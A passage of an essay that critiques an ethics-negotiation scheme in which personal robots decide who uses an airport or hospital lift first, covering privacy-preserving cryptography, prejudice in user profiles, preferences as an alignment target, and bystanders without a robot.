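Deleting data conflicts with the record of decisions that Autili and colleagues want regulators to have. They also ask how a system can keep updating its model of people's ethics without violating their privacy or letting someone manipulate the model, but they don't answer this question. Each robot could keep only its own user's data and the outcome, in a log the user controls. An inspector could then reconstruct a disputed encounter if both users agreed to share their logs.

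### Computing the result without disclosure

Memon and colleagues suggest two techniques from cryptography but don't use them. *Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't read.

In the hospital, Alice's robot could encrypt a list of 17 ones and zeros showing which of the 17 dispositions her conditions activate. Bob's robot would multiply each entry by Bob's grade for that disposition and add up the results, giving 14 in an encrypted form it couldn't read. A further protocol would compare the 14 with Bob's own 13 and reveal only which was larger. The robots would do the same with Alice's grades, then combine the two comparisons into one of three results: Alice goes first, Bob goes first, or the fallback rule decides. A failed negotiation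 would no longer expose anybody's medical history.

Some information would still leak through the result. When Bob's robot gives way, he can work out that Alice's conditions activate at least four dispositions, since no three are worth more than 12 by his grades. A dishonest user could learn much more by setting his grade for pregnant people to 1 and all his other grades to 0, and declaring no conditions of his own. His robot would then give way only to people who say they are pregnant, so he would learn whether Alice had said so even if her list were encrypted. To prevent this, the app could reject nearly empty profiles and limit how often a user can edit his grades.

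Encryption makes false claims harder to notice because the other side never sees them. It would have to be combined with signed certificates that the program can check without opening them. Encryption also can't hide conditions that are already visible, such as a broken leg in a plaster cast. And if Bob asks why he had to wait, his robot could tell him only that Alice's claim was stronger, which he may find hard to accept from a machine.

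### Prejudice within the law

A profile can contain prejudice as well as kindness. Alice's airport grade for non-native speakers is 1, which could mean that she thinks poor English is a minor difficulty at a lift or that she dislikes foreigners.

Donati and colleagues accept that their approach will also empower people whose values others reject. They compare it to a free press, which people value whatever the papers print. They add that recording a preference doesn't mean endorsing it, and that hard ethics will stop a system from acting on unlawful preferences. They also see some use in recording dubious preferences, because doing so makes a moral profile more realistic and may prompt reflection. They acknowledge that their answer depends on the quality of the law. Stricter law and hard ethics also leave individuals less room for their own preferences.

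This works for a passenger who wants people of his own religion to go first, provided the law forbids the airport from applying such a priority. It fails with a passenger who rates every need but his own at zero, because he breaks no law. His robot never gives way, yet considerate passengers' robots still give way to him when he is ill.

It also leaves open whose conduct the law should judge. Anti-discrimination laws mostly bind employers, public bodies and businesses, not private people deciding whom to let past. A man who never holds a door for foreigners is probably within the law, but if an airport's robots act on the same preference on behalf of a thousand passengers, people with foreign accents will wait longer throughout the building, and the airport may be liable. Checking each profile separately wouldn't detect this. The airport should compare average waiting times between groups.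 This requires sensitive data about passengers, so a trial with volunteers would be safer than routine monitoring.

The comparison with the press is also weak, because readers can ignore an offensive newspaper but Bob can't ignore a robot that keeps him out of the lift. The paper's aim of giving a voice to users whom digital systems now ignore is a better argument. It is a reason to let people express their morals, but not to give them unlimited power over how long others wait.

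Designers can limit the harm without examining users' motives. The list of dispositions can include needs, such as difficulty with signs in English, and leave out identities, such as nationality. The airport can also set a minimum grade for serious needs. If the minimum for disabled people is 3, a user can be more generous but not less. For profiles that contain exceptions or written instructions, the app can run pairs of test cases that differ only in a passenger's religion or ethnic origin and flag any difference in the results.

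### Preferences and reasons

A more basic objection is that the robots weigh grades, which are evidence of what people think about moral reasons, rather than the reasons themselves. If every passenger graded injuries at zero, standing in a queue would hurt an injured man just as much, and he would have the same claim to the lift. On this view, two robots can agree perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

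The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that preferences are a poor target for AI. *Position* (2024), a review of research on aligning AI with people, lists three of his objections: people prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances.

The last objection is especially serious for RobEthiChor. A disabled traveller who has always had to wait, and no longer expects anything else, might grade disabled people at 1 and people with tight connections at 3. His robot would then let every passenger with a tight connection go ahead of him, even though his grades reflect resignation rather than generosity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises similar concerns about inferring what people value from their clicks, since preferences may be misinformed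 or harmful as well as adaptive.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), hold that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is at best a proxy for these. They also criticise combining many people's preferences into one target, arguing that this hides real disagreement about values and confuses judgments about a particular norm with what people want overall. They favour a contractualist approach, in which a rule is justified if the people it affects could agree to it. Each AI system would then follow norms suited to its role, so a lift robot and a robot that sorts emergency patients would not need the same ones.

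This criticism applies only partly to graded dispositions. When Alice rates how strong a claim an injury gives anybody, she states a moral belief, which is closer to a value than a click is. According to *Position*, Gabriel himself regards values as the best available target but notes that somebody still has to choose which values and whose. But sincere moral beliefs can be mistaken, and a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't record why Alice holds hers.

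Defenders of autonomy reply that people are entitled to act on their own moral judgment even when it is imperfect. If Alice wants to stand on a bad leg so that an old man can sit down sooner, a machine that overrules her for her own good treats her like a child. Reasonable people also disagree about whether injury matters more than age. If the machine doesn't follow Alice's answer, it will follow the manufacturer's, which has no better claim to be right.

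This reply is strong when Alice gives up her own place but weaker when she keeps somebody else waiting. Autonomy gives her authority over what is hers, but the lift belongs to the airport, and Bob has as much right to use it as she does. Respect for autonomy therefore supports letting users be as generous as they like with what is theirs, while the objection about reasons supports shared minimum grades, which passengers, disabled people's organisations and staff could agree on before anybody fills in a profile. Above those minimums, each user's own grades would apply.

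The app shouldn't overrule the disabled traveller who expects to wait, but it can ask him about his grade. It might show him that other users grade his condition at 4, and that his robot gave way on nine of his last ten trips. If he still wants a 1, respecting his autonomy favours keeping it. The app should show him this information only after he has graded, for the same reason that it hides the defaults while users answer.

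### People without a robot

Memon and colleagues' rule accounts for only two robots and their users. But other people use lifts, including children, cleaners, passengers without smartphones and people who don't want to share their medical history. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user's interests or other people's as well.

Robots should only exchange their own users' places, at least when the people between those users haven't agreed to anything else. This rule would protect many people who have no part in the agreement. Suppose Alice is first in the queue, Elena, who has no robot, is second, and Bob is third. If Alice lets Bob in ahead of her, Elena drops to third. If Alice and Bob swap places instead, Elena stays second, though she may still lose a little time if Bob takes longer to board.

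Swapping doesn't help a bystander who has a strong claim of her own. If Elena is on crutches, she may deserve to go before both of them. The robots could use cameras to detect the crutches, but they would be collecting health data about somebody who never agreed to it, and would miss conditions that don't show. A button beside the lift would be better. Anyone could press it to ask for priority without giving a reason, and the robots would give the request a standard grade set by the airport. Some people would press it without needing to, so staff should be able to step in when the queue gets long.
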